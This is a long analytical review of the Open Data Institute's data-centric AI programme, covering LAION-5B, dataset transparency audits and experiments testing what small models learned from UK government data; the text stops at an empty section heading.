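# The Open Data Institute's research programme on data for AI

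## What the programme is and why it starts from data

The Open Data Institute (ODI) is a British non-profit company that works on how organisations publish, share and govern data. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt founded it in 2012. In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the ODI launched a research programme called data-centric AI, led by its Director of Research, Elena Simperl. The ODI adopted a slogan that AI researchers already used, "without data, there is no AI", and concluded from it that governments that want safe and accountable AI must pay attention to the data behind it as well as to models and computing power.

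The Open Data Institute says the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation provided $250,000 for the programme's launch and a year of research on responsible data stewardship. It also lists Omidyar and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as supporters. That department runs British AI policy, so one of the funders was also a main audience for the programme's advice.

The Open Data Institute set three aims. "Make data AI-ready" meant improving datasets so that they represent the country or setting where a system will work, respect copyright, privacy and workers' rights, and have someone to maintain them. "Make AI data accessible and usable" meant documenting datasets, agreeing common standards and opening access to small firms and to people working on problems such as climate and infectious disease. "Make AI systems use data responsibly" covered licences, training for engineers,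 and whether companies should have to share where their data came from. The institute set these aims because, in its view, many AI datasets are small, synthetic or unrepresentative, so models score well on the available data but do worse on real problems.

The term "data-centric AI" began among engineers. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, promoted it to counter the habit of keeping a dataset fixed and adjusting only the model. In the data-centric approach, a team trains a model, looks at which examples it gets wrong, corrects the labels or adds more examples of the difficult kind, and trains again. The ODI broadened the term to cover all the data assets, tools, standards, practices and communities behind AI. This broader meaning includes law, labour and institutions, which engineers don't need to consider when fixing labels.

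### Where data enters an AI system

*What do we mean by 'without data, there is no AI'?* (Snaith, 2023), the programme's first short paper, describes how data is used at each stage of an AI system's life. Developers collect and clean training data, the records from which a model learns. They test the model on other data and measure its success with shared benchmarks (standard sets of questions or images). Once the system is running, its users enter their own data.

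A later taxonomy from the Open Data Institute sorts data by whether people use it to develop, deploy or monitor AI. It includes prompts, records of how a model performs in practice, and even model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned. Under a definition this wide, the slogan is hard to deny but not very informative, because every AI risk involves data if the model itself counts as data. The safety case depends on a narrower definition of data as something that somebody chose and could have chosen differently.

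### The safety argument

A model picks up what is in its data, including errors, prejudices and illegal material, so harm can begin long before anybody switches the system on. Snaith notes that a regulator or researcher who examines a large model finds millions of numbers that nobody can read, so the dataset is often the only part of the system that a person can inspect for causes. But most developers do not publish their datasets, and some do not document them even internally. Snaith therefore concludes that rules and institutions for data are a means of controlling AI: public audits of datasets, mandatory reports on training sources, and ways of holding someone accountable for harm from bad data.

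The focus on data was partly a protest about priorities. In the same month as the launch, governments at the UK's AI safety summit had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of advanced AI. Snaith complained that many announcements at the time focused on national security and the most powerful models and left out transparency. The Open Data Institute went further, arguing that governments could not deliver on the declaration without attending to data infrastructure. That claim is stronger than the argument supports, because although harms can start in data, Snaith's paper does not count how many do. The paper also raises the option of stopping AI development altogether if the risks prove uncontrollable, but knowledge of datasets would help only a little with that decision.

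### LAION-5B

The Open Data Institute (2023) dates its short paper to 22 December 2023. Two days earlier, a Stanford report had provided a test case by revealing illegal images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the popular image generator Stable Diffusion.

LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled a list of more than five billion links to images, with captions, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It distributed only the list, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to fetch the images themselves. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harms, searched the list for child sexual abuse material. He combined several methods because the law forbids researchers from simply looking for such images (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

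He described the procedure in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). He began with entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably explicit. He sent those links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view them. He then searched the dataset for entries mathematically close to the confirmed matches and checked those the same way. About 30% of the links he tested were already dead, so models had probably trained on more such images than he could find.

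404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008. Snaith, writing as the news broke, gave "over 3000" and dropped the word "suspected". LAION withdrew the dataset at once and spent eight months cleaning it. LAION (2024), in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, reported removing 2,236 links and treated that figure as an upper limit that refuted larger estimates. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found. LAION's count cannot show whether he was right, because LAION matched exact fingerprints, which fail if a file has been altered even slightly, against lists of material that child-protection bodies already knew about.

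The case supports the ODI's point about outsiders well. Thiel could do the audit only because LAION had published its list, and he suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treated the case as an extreme example of developers lacking clear records or failing to share them, which is odd, given that LAION had shared more than almost anyone.

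The case for involving institutions is even stronger. LAION had filtered its list with keywords, but some were useless because people who post abuse images do not caption them "underaged". According to Thiel, a child-protection organisation could have helped LAION screen out every known image while it was assembling the list. LAION largely agreed, concluding that filters alone are unreliable and that anyone compiling web data should use the fingerprint lists such organisations keep. LAION also needed expert help to repair the dataset. A public record of only the few thousand deleted links would have shown people where to find abuse images, so LAION hid them among tens of millions of other deletions. There is also one instance of a data audit stopping a product, Google's image generator Imagen, which was built on a LAION dataset. Fortune (2023) reported that Google decided against releasing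 it in 2022 after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

The causal step is less certain. Before the Stanford report, researchers had assumed that image models produced abuse imagery by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children. The report identified a second way but did not rule out the first. Thiel stressed to Hendrix that these models are very good at combining concepts, and that the early ones had learned from pictures of both children and adult sexual activity. Deleting every illegal image would have left that ability in place. Lawful photographs also carry a risk. Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset and warned that training on them helps models make convincing fakes of real children. LAION removed the links it was given.

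By the time anyone examined the dataset, most of the harm came from the models instead, according to Thiel. Probably thousands of models had been derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them tuned by hobbyists to produce explicit images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its analysts judged to show realistic child abuse in 2025, and notes that people can tune models on photographs of real abuse. Those photographs are also training data, but disclosure rules will not reach the people who use them.

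### Stewardship, assurance and data work

Institutions may be the most promising part of the argument, and the programme made promises about two of their functions in particular, data stewardship and data assurance. Data stewardship means looking after a dataset on others' behalf, including deciding who may use it and for what. Data assurance means checking, and showing others, that data and the practices around it deserve trust for a given use.

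The ODI had a working example of data stewardship in INSIGHT, a repository of anonymised eye scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and University Hospitals Birmingham. Researchers use the scans to study eye disease and to train AI models. Beginning in 2020, the ODI helped to set up a panel that reviews requests for access. As the ODI describes the design, INSIGHT first checks that a request is technically and legally feasible. The panel, initially ten people who included patients with sight-threatening conditions, then recommends that INSIGHT grant the request, grant it with conditions, defer it or refuse it. INSIGHT must explain its decision if it doesn't follow certain advice. The panel is called the Data Trust Advisory Board, but the ODI says it is not a data trust, because the hospitals stay legally accountable for the data and the members only advise. Patients and members of the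 public still scrutinise each application at Moorfields.

INSIGHT works because a patient panel can turn down requests for its data. No panel could have done this for LAION-5B, because the images were on the open web. In Mozilla's Common Voice project, volunteers contribute speech knowing what it is for, much of it in languages that other datasets neglect. The ODI presented INSIGHT and Common Voice to 45 invited officials, academics and industry and civil society figures in October 2024. The programme created neither project. Its own output on the subject was mostly a literature review in three reports, in which the ODI found gaps in documentation and little guidance on who should have access to data while developers train and evaluate models.

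The programme produced very little on assurance. The ODI's main statement on the subject, *Data assurance* (Davies, Allen and colleagues, 2023), predates the programme. It argued that nobody can vouch for an AI system without first vouching for the data that goes into it, and listed checks such as verifying a dataset's sources and its conformity to a specification. The programme then promised a review of assurance for machine-learning data and called for standard practices. None of the 21 latest reports in the ODI's 2026 catalogue has assurance in its title. A separate, government-funded ODI project developed two assessment tools and a list of nine data practices, which the ODI compares to Cyber Essentials, the British certificate for basic cyber security. But those tools assess how an organisation handles data, so a buyer could not use them to check whether a particular training set is sound.

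The work on labour is more substantial. People collect, label and filter the data for AI, often as piecework in poorer countries. In a 2024 policy paper, the Open Data Institute gathered evidence on their conditions, including a *Time* investigation that found Kenyan workers earning under $2 an hour, cases of workers encountering graphic suicide content without warning or counselling, and a letter from 97 Kenyan data workers to President Biden. The institute asked the British government to make labour rights part of its AI safety agenda. Its *Mapping the role of data work in AI supply chains* then classified the tasks and found a widespread lack of transparency and few standards. The benefit of looking past the model is clearest here, since no test of a finished chatbot could reveal what its labellers earned. The work also reveals a gap in the stewardship examples. Patients have seats on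 the INSIGHT panel, but according to Simperl, in *No data, no AI* (2026), governance models almost entirely ignore the people who produce data for AI.

### How far the argument reaches

Some other risks also clearly come from data. If developers use a random sample of patient records to train a model to spot secondary infections in intensive care, most of the patients will be uninfected and the model will tend to miss those who are infected. Anyone who knew the make-up of the sample could predict this error. Other examples are leaks of personal information from a model's training set and breaches of copyright. In each case, someone with the dataset can identify the cause.

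Other risks can't be traced to particular data. A model can combine harmless things into something harmful, as the image generators did. It can write a persuasive lie using accurate sources, or help a criminal with knowledge from ordinary textbooks. A lender can use a well-documented model to discriminate. For these risks, it seems more useful to know what a model can do and who is using it for what. Thiel, who does not oppose transparency, told Hendrix that regulators should look harder at these questions. This raises the question of why the programme starts with data instead of just testing models.

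Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, replies to this in *Policy Questions Blog 1*, a statement for a panel of the US National AI Advisory Committee. It argues in part that the science of evaluation is young and lacks the safety tests that regulation by performance would need. That was a fair description when the statement appeared, but better tests would weaken the objection. The point about contamination is stronger. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, and nobody can rule that out without knowing what the training data contained. So even a regulator who cares only about behaviour has a reason to ask about data.

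The statement proposes a modest minimum: developers would list the datasets behind a system, with their sizes, purposes and sources, and the terms on which they were obtained. It acknowledges that this would be necessary but not sufficient. LAION-5B suggests how far short it might fall. LAION had named its source from the start, and people in the field had shared anecdotes about what the dataset contained, but nobody quantified this until Thiel examined the entries themselves. A list of sources shows an investigator where to look, but the investigation still requires access, legal protection and months of work.

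### The programme's later course

According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), the programme's first-year outputs included a white paper for policymakers and an index of what AI developers disclose. The work later continued with a prototype of a National Data Library, the British government's scheme for public-sector data. In 2026, Simperl restated the three aims almost unchanged and called them more urgent, but her reasons had changed. She wrote about companies whose internal data is too messy for AI, the subject of a new ODI programme with the software firm SAP, and about AI agents, models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as search. Agents find data, combine it and sometimes write back to it, so they need machine-readable information about where it came from and how far to rely on it. She argued that an agent without this information does not deserve trust. That is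 reasonable, but even flawless data may not be enough to make an agent trustworthy.

In late September 2026 the ODI launched Data Foundations for AI in New York with the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data. It focuses on governments that want to use AI in public services but lack the policies, systems and skills to manage their data well. Pressing AI companies to open their records is no longer the starting point. The ODI's *The infrastructure we can't afford to overlook in the race for AI* reports that participants at the launch wanted the definition widened again to include the relationships and forums through which citizens, especially marginalised groups, influence how governments share and use data. Ghana's Government Statistician, Alhassan Iddrisu, pressed the organisers on what better data would deliver in healthcare, food security and climate action. The ODI agreed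 that public participation matters but said that consultation should not hold up every decision. It has not yet decided how large a part participation will play in the collaboration.

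## Audits of what AI developers disclose about their data

In 2023 Jack Hardinges, Elena Simperl and Nigel Shadbolt argued for disclosure in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. According to the Open Data Institute's summary of their article, generative AI depends on enormous, unwieldy and opaque collections of data that companies fail to document publicly. This makes it hard for developers, researchers, ethicists and lawmakers to deal with bias, harmful content, copyright and risks to personal data. Their criticism covered the data used for a model's first, general training (pre-training), the smaller sets used to adapt it to a task (fine-tuning), and how companies source and label both.

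In a 2024 policy paper, the Open Data Institute listed what a developer should disclose about a dataset: its size and source, who created it and how, how the developer added to it or filtered it, its licence, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. A developer could disclose all of this without publishing the data. The institute wanted the information for both pre-training and fine-tuning data. It cited the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who had noticed that companies tend to describe only their fine-tuning data, if they publish anything, although the pre-training sets are larger, messier and more likely to contain harmful or copyrighted material.

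Documentation can describe a dataset, a model or a whole product. A datasheet or dataset card describes how one dataset was made, what it contains, and any known legal or ethical problems. A model card covers a trained model, and a good one names the datasets used to build it. A product may combine several models with filters and further data, so anyone tracing a fault in the product needs documentation of the whole system, starting with the names of the models it uses. Even an excellent datasheet won't help a person harmed by a product if nobody has disclosed that the product's model was trained on that dataset.

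### Systems involved in incidents

By 2024, Stanford researchers had twice graded the best-known foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The ODI's researchers examined a wider range of systems, choosing ones that had already caused public concern. They started with 642 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and narrowed these to 135 incidents and then to 54 systems.

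The researchers could not identify the underlying model for 29 of the 54 systems. They scored the other 25 on ten yes-or-no indicators about data, taken from Stanford's index. The average score was 2 out of 10. Nine models scored zero, which is 36%, though the paper gives 40%. Developers most often disclosed how they selected and cleaned the data, but did so for only 40% of the models. Fewer models had information about the data's size or sources. According to the Open Data Institute, almost no system came with information about copyrighted or personal material, and none of the 25 had any about licences.

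By these measures, an outsider could have learned nothing about the data behind 38 of the 54 systems, counting the 29 unidentified systems and the nine that scored zero. The missing names may be the more useful finding. Without a name, a researcher can't look up the model card, find the datasets it lists, or check whether a dataset with known faults was among them, however well somebody else documented the data. This is also the easiest gap to close, because a company that names its model reveals at most who its supplier is.

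The study was small and exploratory. One person did the coding, so nobody checked the judgements. The researchers did not contact the companies, and counted information as missing if they could not find it. They used only incidents reported in English. Their indicators were designed for foundation models, and some fit badly with narrow tools trained on one firm's own records. The study had no comparison group of systems without incidents, so the results cannot show that systems whose developers disclose less go wrong more often.

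### The AI Data Transparency Index

The ODI then built its own index because, it said, people had developed many formats for documenting data but had done little research into what readers of that documentation need. Guests at its October 2024 event helped shape the design in a workshop. The ODI reports that they considered figures such as sample sizes an important foundation but not enough on their own. They also wanted to know why a developer had included or excluded certain data, how it had processed the data, and what alternatives it had considered. They thought it would be hard to serve several audiences at once, since a regulator and a member of the public need different amounts of detail.

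The index grades the "maturity" of a provider's practice instead of adding up disclosed facts. The Open Data Institute rated five providers high because they had detailed and accessible documentation, used transparency tools consistently, and volunteered explanations of their decisions. It rated six medium because they met some criteria but not consistently. The other eleven, half the total, were rated low because they shared little or poor-quality information.

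It is not quite clear whether the institute was grading models or the companies that provide them. It says that it assessed 22 models, but its three groups, which also add up to 22, consist of "model providers". The difference matters because one company can document an open model thoroughly and say almost nothing about its commercial one. The institute also infers "a general reluctance to be open" from the low scores, which may be right, but a small team with no time to write documentation would also score low.

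Asking developers for reasons seems a real improvement on counting the facts they disclose. A developer that publishes only a token count tells a patient or a journalist very little. However, a maturity level involves more judgement than a yes-or-no indicator, and a company that disagrees with its rating has fewer specifics to dispute. The institute used the index to call for minimum standards centred on users' needs, which would at least make the judgement more predictable.

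The ODI called this index a first version and planned to add more models, more views from users, machine-readable data and interactive maps of AI supply chains. In September 2026, its catalogue of reports showed no second edition among its recent work. Much of an index's value comes from repeating it, and Stanford's index is the better source for tracking how disclosure has changed.

### Stanford's scores

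*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. It was the third edition of the index that the ODI's researchers had borrowed from, and its method was much more labour-intensive than theirs. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Every company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, and the exchanges that followed raised the average score by almost ten points. This is some reason to think the ODI's incident study, which skipped this step, missed information that existed.

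Two groups of indicators deal most directly with data. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including which public datasets it used, whether it crawled the web, which sources it licensed, and how it paid and protected data workers. Five cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it. The table gives the share of available points that each company received.

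| Company (model) | Acquisition of data | Properties of data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | 92% | 0% |
| Writer (Palmyra X5) | 58% | 40% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 33% | 0% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 8% | 0% |
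| Midjourney (V7) | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral (Medium 3) | 0% | 0% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

IBM's high scores raise these averages, which fall to 25% and about 8% without it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on properties, and the three that scored 20% had disclosed only the size of their data. AI21 Labs described almost everything about how it obtained its data, but nothing it disclosed about what the data was like counted towards its score. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all let anyone download their models, so publishing a model's weights evidently does not lead a company to describe its data.

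On contamination, not even IBM earned a point: no company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

The overall average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this does not prove that companies became less open, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. Other findings are better evidence of decline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

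That fall in participation is a bad sign for audits in general, because companies had disclosed more when asked. In 2024, as Wan and colleagues recall, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators at the team's request. Without the companies' help, auditors have to search for disclosures themselves. In 2025 the team built an AI agent on Claude 4 to search for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. For five of them, it found more than human searchers had. But it added almost nothing on the indicators that include data and compute, where it missed up to eight disclosures per company that people had found. The team attributes this to the information sitting deep in a few long documents, which is one argument for the machine-readable documentation that the ODI promotes.

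The scores cover only what the companies have said about their flagship models of May 2025.

### Developers' objections and the ODI's replies

Competition is the reason developers give most openly for withholding information about their data. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of how it had built its dataset, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. IBM's *Data transparency risk for AI* likewise says that organisations limit disclosure to protect trade secrets and make their models harder to copy.

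The Open Data Institute (ODI) replied mainly by appealing to the public interest. It said regulators need to assess the data to see whether a company has obeyed the law, and people who use a system or are subject to it are more likely to trust it if they understand how it was made. The institute quoted the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who compared releasing an unexamined model to flying an airliner on experimental fuel. In his comparison, requiring airlines to disclose what fuel they use does not stop them innovating. This slightly favours the ODI's position, because fuel is rarely an airline's main advantage over its rivals, whereas a mixture of training data may well be an AI company's.

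*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) separates four levels of disclosure that serve different purposes. A list of sources mainly helps people check their rights. The exact mixture of data helps with theoretical evaluation, the filtering method with replication, and the full dataset with building open-source models. A competitor would presumably gain most from the mixture and the filtering method, while a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her books needs only a sufficiently detailed list. Trade secrecy is therefore a fair reason to withhold some of this information, but a weak one for withholding all of it. The ODI also backed proposals for developers to report to a regulator. Confidential reports would protect trade secrets better, but the novelist would not be able to see them.

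Companies' concern about liability is harder to answer. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and mention that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. The ODI's policy paper cites a *Washington Post* investigation which concluded that many companies do not document their data even internally, because they fear finding personal information, copyrighted material and other data taken without consent. Such a company has good reason not to disclose, and the ODI's argument that disclosure benefits the public does not change that, which is presumably why the institute asked for mandatory reporting.

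Even when privacy is a good reason not to publish a dataset, a developer should still say that it contains personal information, which is all the ODI asks for in its list. The *Post*'s finding even makes privacy an argument for disclosure, since a company that has avoided looking for personal data can't be protecting it very well.

Cost is another obstacle to disclosure. One company that declined to take part in Stanford's index said that its team was too busy. Another said that this sort of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. The ODI is trying to make documentation cheaper through shared standards. It co-chairs the group that develops Croissant, a format for metadata (information that describes a dataset) that lets software read and search datasets. Some people at the October 2024 workshop doubted that Croissant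 would be cheap to apply at scale.

There is now better evidence on the burden of disclosure than when the ODI made this argument. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for the public summaries of training data that EU law now requires, and assessed five, mostly by open-source developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. As of March 2026, they had found none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. A summary may be harder for OpenAI to produce than for small teams with open data, which have fewer secrets to protect and fewer lawyers to consult, but it is hard to believe that OpenAI lacks the resources.

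### What a score cannot show

Auditors who count disclosures mostly rely on what companies say. In Stanford's audit, a company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it, or by stating clearly that a contract forbids disclosure. This is a reasonable way to measure candour, but readers still don't get the information. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies that gave outsiders such as auditors access to its training data, so outsiders could not check the other 12 companies' statements against their data.

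A company can also unknowingly disclose incorrect information about its data. MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024) describes how information about where data came from and how others may use it often gets lost or confused as people combine and recombine datasets. A developer that copies a licence from the latest version may be repeating somebody else's mistake. Blankvoort warns that many openly licensed datasets still contain copyrighted material. Catching such errors means examining the datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, tries to do this by tracing the origins and licences of AI datasets.

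True and complete documentation may still describe bad data. LAION would have done well on several of these indicators while its list contained links to images of child abuse. A description of a dataset also doesn't reveal much about the choices behind it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that companies will not become accountable while the practices, standards and rationales that shape their systems stay hidden. Participants in the ODI's workshop had asked for much the same information, and the ODI's index gives credit for disclosing it. However, reasons are the easiest part to polish afterwards, and they are harder for an outsider to check than details such as file size.

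None of these audits measured whether disclosure reduces harm. The Open Data Institute says transparency is not an end in itself and helps only if journalists, officials, developers and others can use the information. Testing that would require following particular disclosures to see whether a reader found a fault, the developer fixed it, and the next model behaved better. AI21 Labs raised its Stanford score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, but the index does not show whether the company's training data improved.

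## Experiments with UK government data

Most developers don't say what data their models were trained on, so outsiders have to test the models to find out. In December 2024 the ODI tried this with British government data. Majithia and Simperl (2024) reported two experiments in *Methods to assess the UK government’s current role as a data provider*. In one, they made models forget government web pages and then questioned them about welfare benefits. In the other, they asked models to recall figures from official datasets. They used small models of that year, with roughly two to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. The results are now dated, but the ODI still relies on them. Simperl (2026) drew policy recommendations from both experiments in *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI*, the slides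 of a lecture in Bristol.

### Making models forget welfare pages

The direct way to find out what a source contributes to a model is to train the model again without it. That would have required the developers' training data and a lot of computing power, so the researchers used unlearning, further training that makes a model worse at reproducing chosen material. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. Unlearning raises the loss on a target text and holds it steady on a "safe" text. If θ<sub>t</sub> is the model after t steps, L is the loss and X is a text, each step aims for:

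$$L(\theta_{t+1}(X^{target})) > L(\theta_t(X^{target}))$$

$$L(\theta_{t+1}(X^{safe})) \approx L(\theta_t(X^{safe}))$$

The target was 20 government web pages. Eleven were about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and four were about Child Benefit. The rest covered disability, carers and mental health support for the armed forces. The safe text came from one Wikipedia article on English constitutional law.

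The researchers ran 1,000 steps of this process on five models: two versions each of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and one of Alibaba's Qwen. Each model answered 18 welfare questions and a control question about welfare in the United States, both before and after the process. Majithia compared all 190 answers with the government pages. He counted false statements, omissions and irrelevant additions as knowledge errors, and counted clumsy language and formatting separately.

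Knowledge errors rose by 42.6% on average, while the models wrote about as fluently as before and did no worse on the control. Answers about mental health support for veterans and reservists did not deteriorate, but answers about how Child Benefit interacts with Universal Credit got much worse. Majithia and Simperl thought the difference arose because many other websites cover mental health support. To check, they counted how many of the first ten non-government Google results could answer each question, and found that unlearning did more damage when fewer of the results could.

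The researchers give one example in full, in which a single parent with two children and a low-paid part-time job asks whether they can claim Child Benefit and how it would affect their other benefits. Before unlearning, Llama answered that Universal Credit would fall by the amount of the Child Benefit, because Child Benefit counts as income. The researchers marked this answer as free of error. After unlearning, it answered that Child Benefit usually comes on top of other benefits, but that certain older income-based benefits might affect it. The researchers marked this as wrong, because those benefits do not change how much Child Benefit a parent receives.

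But the first answer is also wrong. According to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *6. Other benefits and tax credits*, Child Benefit does not count as income for Universal Credit. It does count towards the benefit cap, a limit on a household's total benefits, so a capped household can lose money because of it. Llama gave a different reason, though, and described the reduction as a general rule. A parent who believed it might not claim. The example therefore contains one serious mistake before unlearning and a different one afterwards, so the number of serious mistakes did not increase. The second answer is arguably better, since it at least tells the parent that they would usually get both payments. Simperl's 2026 slides still describe the first answer as correct.

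One wrong mark out of 190 has little effect on the average, but the researchers chose to print this example, and Majithia alone coded the answers. If Majithia missed more errors before unlearning than after it, the true increase is smaller than 42.6%.

An increase in errors doesn't show that government websites were a meaningful part of the training data, contrary to the rule in Simperl's slides. Suppose a model had never seen the government's page on Child Benefit but had learned the same rules from a charity's guide. Raising its loss on the government's wording would probably still damage its knowledge of the rules, because the two texts contain much the same information. Researchers could check for this by unlearning the charity's pages instead and comparing the damage, or by asking the model about a British benefit that none of the 20 pages covered. The control on American welfare and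 the safe text on constitutional law are too far from the subject of British benefits to reveal this spillover.

The pattern across questions is better evidence, but it has other explanations. A model probably learns facts least well when they appear on few websites, so almost any damage would affect those facts first. Mental health support, the topic that survived, also accounted for only one of the 20 target pages, compared with eleven for Universal Credit. Government websites very likely do matter to these models, since the pages were all in Common Crawl, but the experiment adds less support for that than the ODI suggests.

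### A larger test of citizens' questions

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), published by the ODI in February 2026, tested whether newer models answer such questions correctly. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's main website. They had a Qwen model write 22,066 questions and expected answers based on those pages, imitating the style of people asking for advice on Reddit and varying the asker's age, income and education. Eleven models then answered from what they had already learned. Seven answered 7,355 questions each, and the other four, all from OpenAI, answered a sample of 500.

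A small Llama model split every answer into separate claims and checked each claim against the expected answer. Precision (P) is the share of a model's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, with a maximum of 1. The score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Average scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The medians were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, so most answers were good and a minority were very bad. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the time. Some of the bad answers could have cost people money. The Open Data Institute reports that one model misstated who can claim Guardian's Allowance, which supports people raising a child whose parents have died. Another wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires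 a court order.

The scores look generous. Claude's answers contained on average 16.6 more claims than the expected answers, which are only about 500 characters long. If each expected fact could support just one claim, a score of 0.87 would need about 57 facts in a typical expected answer. The small Llama model must therefore have accepted several claims based on the same fact, or accepted claims that weren't in the expected answer. However, Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgements and found strong agreement. People also checked the questions and expected answers, but only 100 pairs.

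The Open Data Institute also said that models given examples to follow "spoke less and became less accurate". This was true of five of the eleven models. A sixth gave longer answers but also became less accurate, and the other five became more accurate.

The models got things wrong even though Gov.uk is open, plainly written and easy for crawlers to read, which complicates the programme's argument. The ODI proposes to start by making government sources AI-ready, but the benchmark did not test whether that would help. The natural comparison would be a chatbot that looks up the relevant page before answering. The government has been testing its own assistant, and according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots.

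### Recalling figures from data.gov.uk

The second experiment of 2024 used numerical data. Data.gov.uk, the government's open data portal, provides much of its data in downloadable files that web crawlers can miss. Majithia and Simperl chose five of its datasets: the share of English households with a working smoke alarm, the rate at which police stop and search Black people, injuries to rail workers, deaths in London attributed to air pollution, and an index of the prices farmers pay for supplies. As controls, they added two well-known figures published elsewhere, the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK's population.

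The researchers tested base models, which continue a text, and the chatbot versions of the same models. They gave each base model the start of a sentence or table, and it passed if it supplied the right number. One unfinished sentence, for example, was about how often police in England and Wales stopped and searched Black people in 2020/21 (52.6 per 1,000 people). The researchers tried four wordings, each with no examples, one example or five, using figures from earlier years as the examples. They asked each chatbot one direct question per dataset. That makes 13 tests per model and dataset, or 195 for the data.gov.uk figures. Five of the 195 succeeded, all of them about smoke alarms.

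| Model (base and chatbot versions) | Control figures recalled | data.gov.uk figures recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 26 | 3 of 65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 of 26 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0 of 26 | 2 of 65 |

The controls undermine the result. Qwen never produced the Bank of England's interest rate, which almost certainly appears many times in web training data. The test can therefore miss figures that a model was trained on, so the failures of Qwen and Gemma are only weak evidence that the other figures were missing from their training data.

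Llama's results are more informative because it recalled most of the controls and very few of the other figures. But thousands of pages repeat the interest rate, and hardly any give the number of injured rail workers. A model can train on a number a few times without being able to repeat it later. The Open Source Initiative's *Governments as data providers for AI*, a summary of a webinar on this research, says that models couldn't reliably recall even figures that had also appeared in places such as the *Guardian*.

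The tally has other weaknesses. Chatbots declined to answer in 13 of the 15 tests on data.gov.uk figures. Majithia and Simperl say that a refusal is not evidence that a model lacks the data, but their total of 195 includes the refusals. The successes are doubtful too. Both of Qwen's came when the prompt already listed figures for five earlier years, and smoke-alarm ownership presumably changes slowly, so Qwen may have guessed the answers rather than recalled them.

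The ODI's conclusion that "data.gov.uk is not a data provider for AI" is too strong. Its experiments showed only that three families of small models could not quote a few obscure statistics, and it isn't obvious that models should be able to. Someone who asks about smoke alarms is better served by a model that looks up the latest figure than by one that reproduces an old one from its training data, and looking it up depends on how the government publishes its data.

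### The framework for AI-ready data

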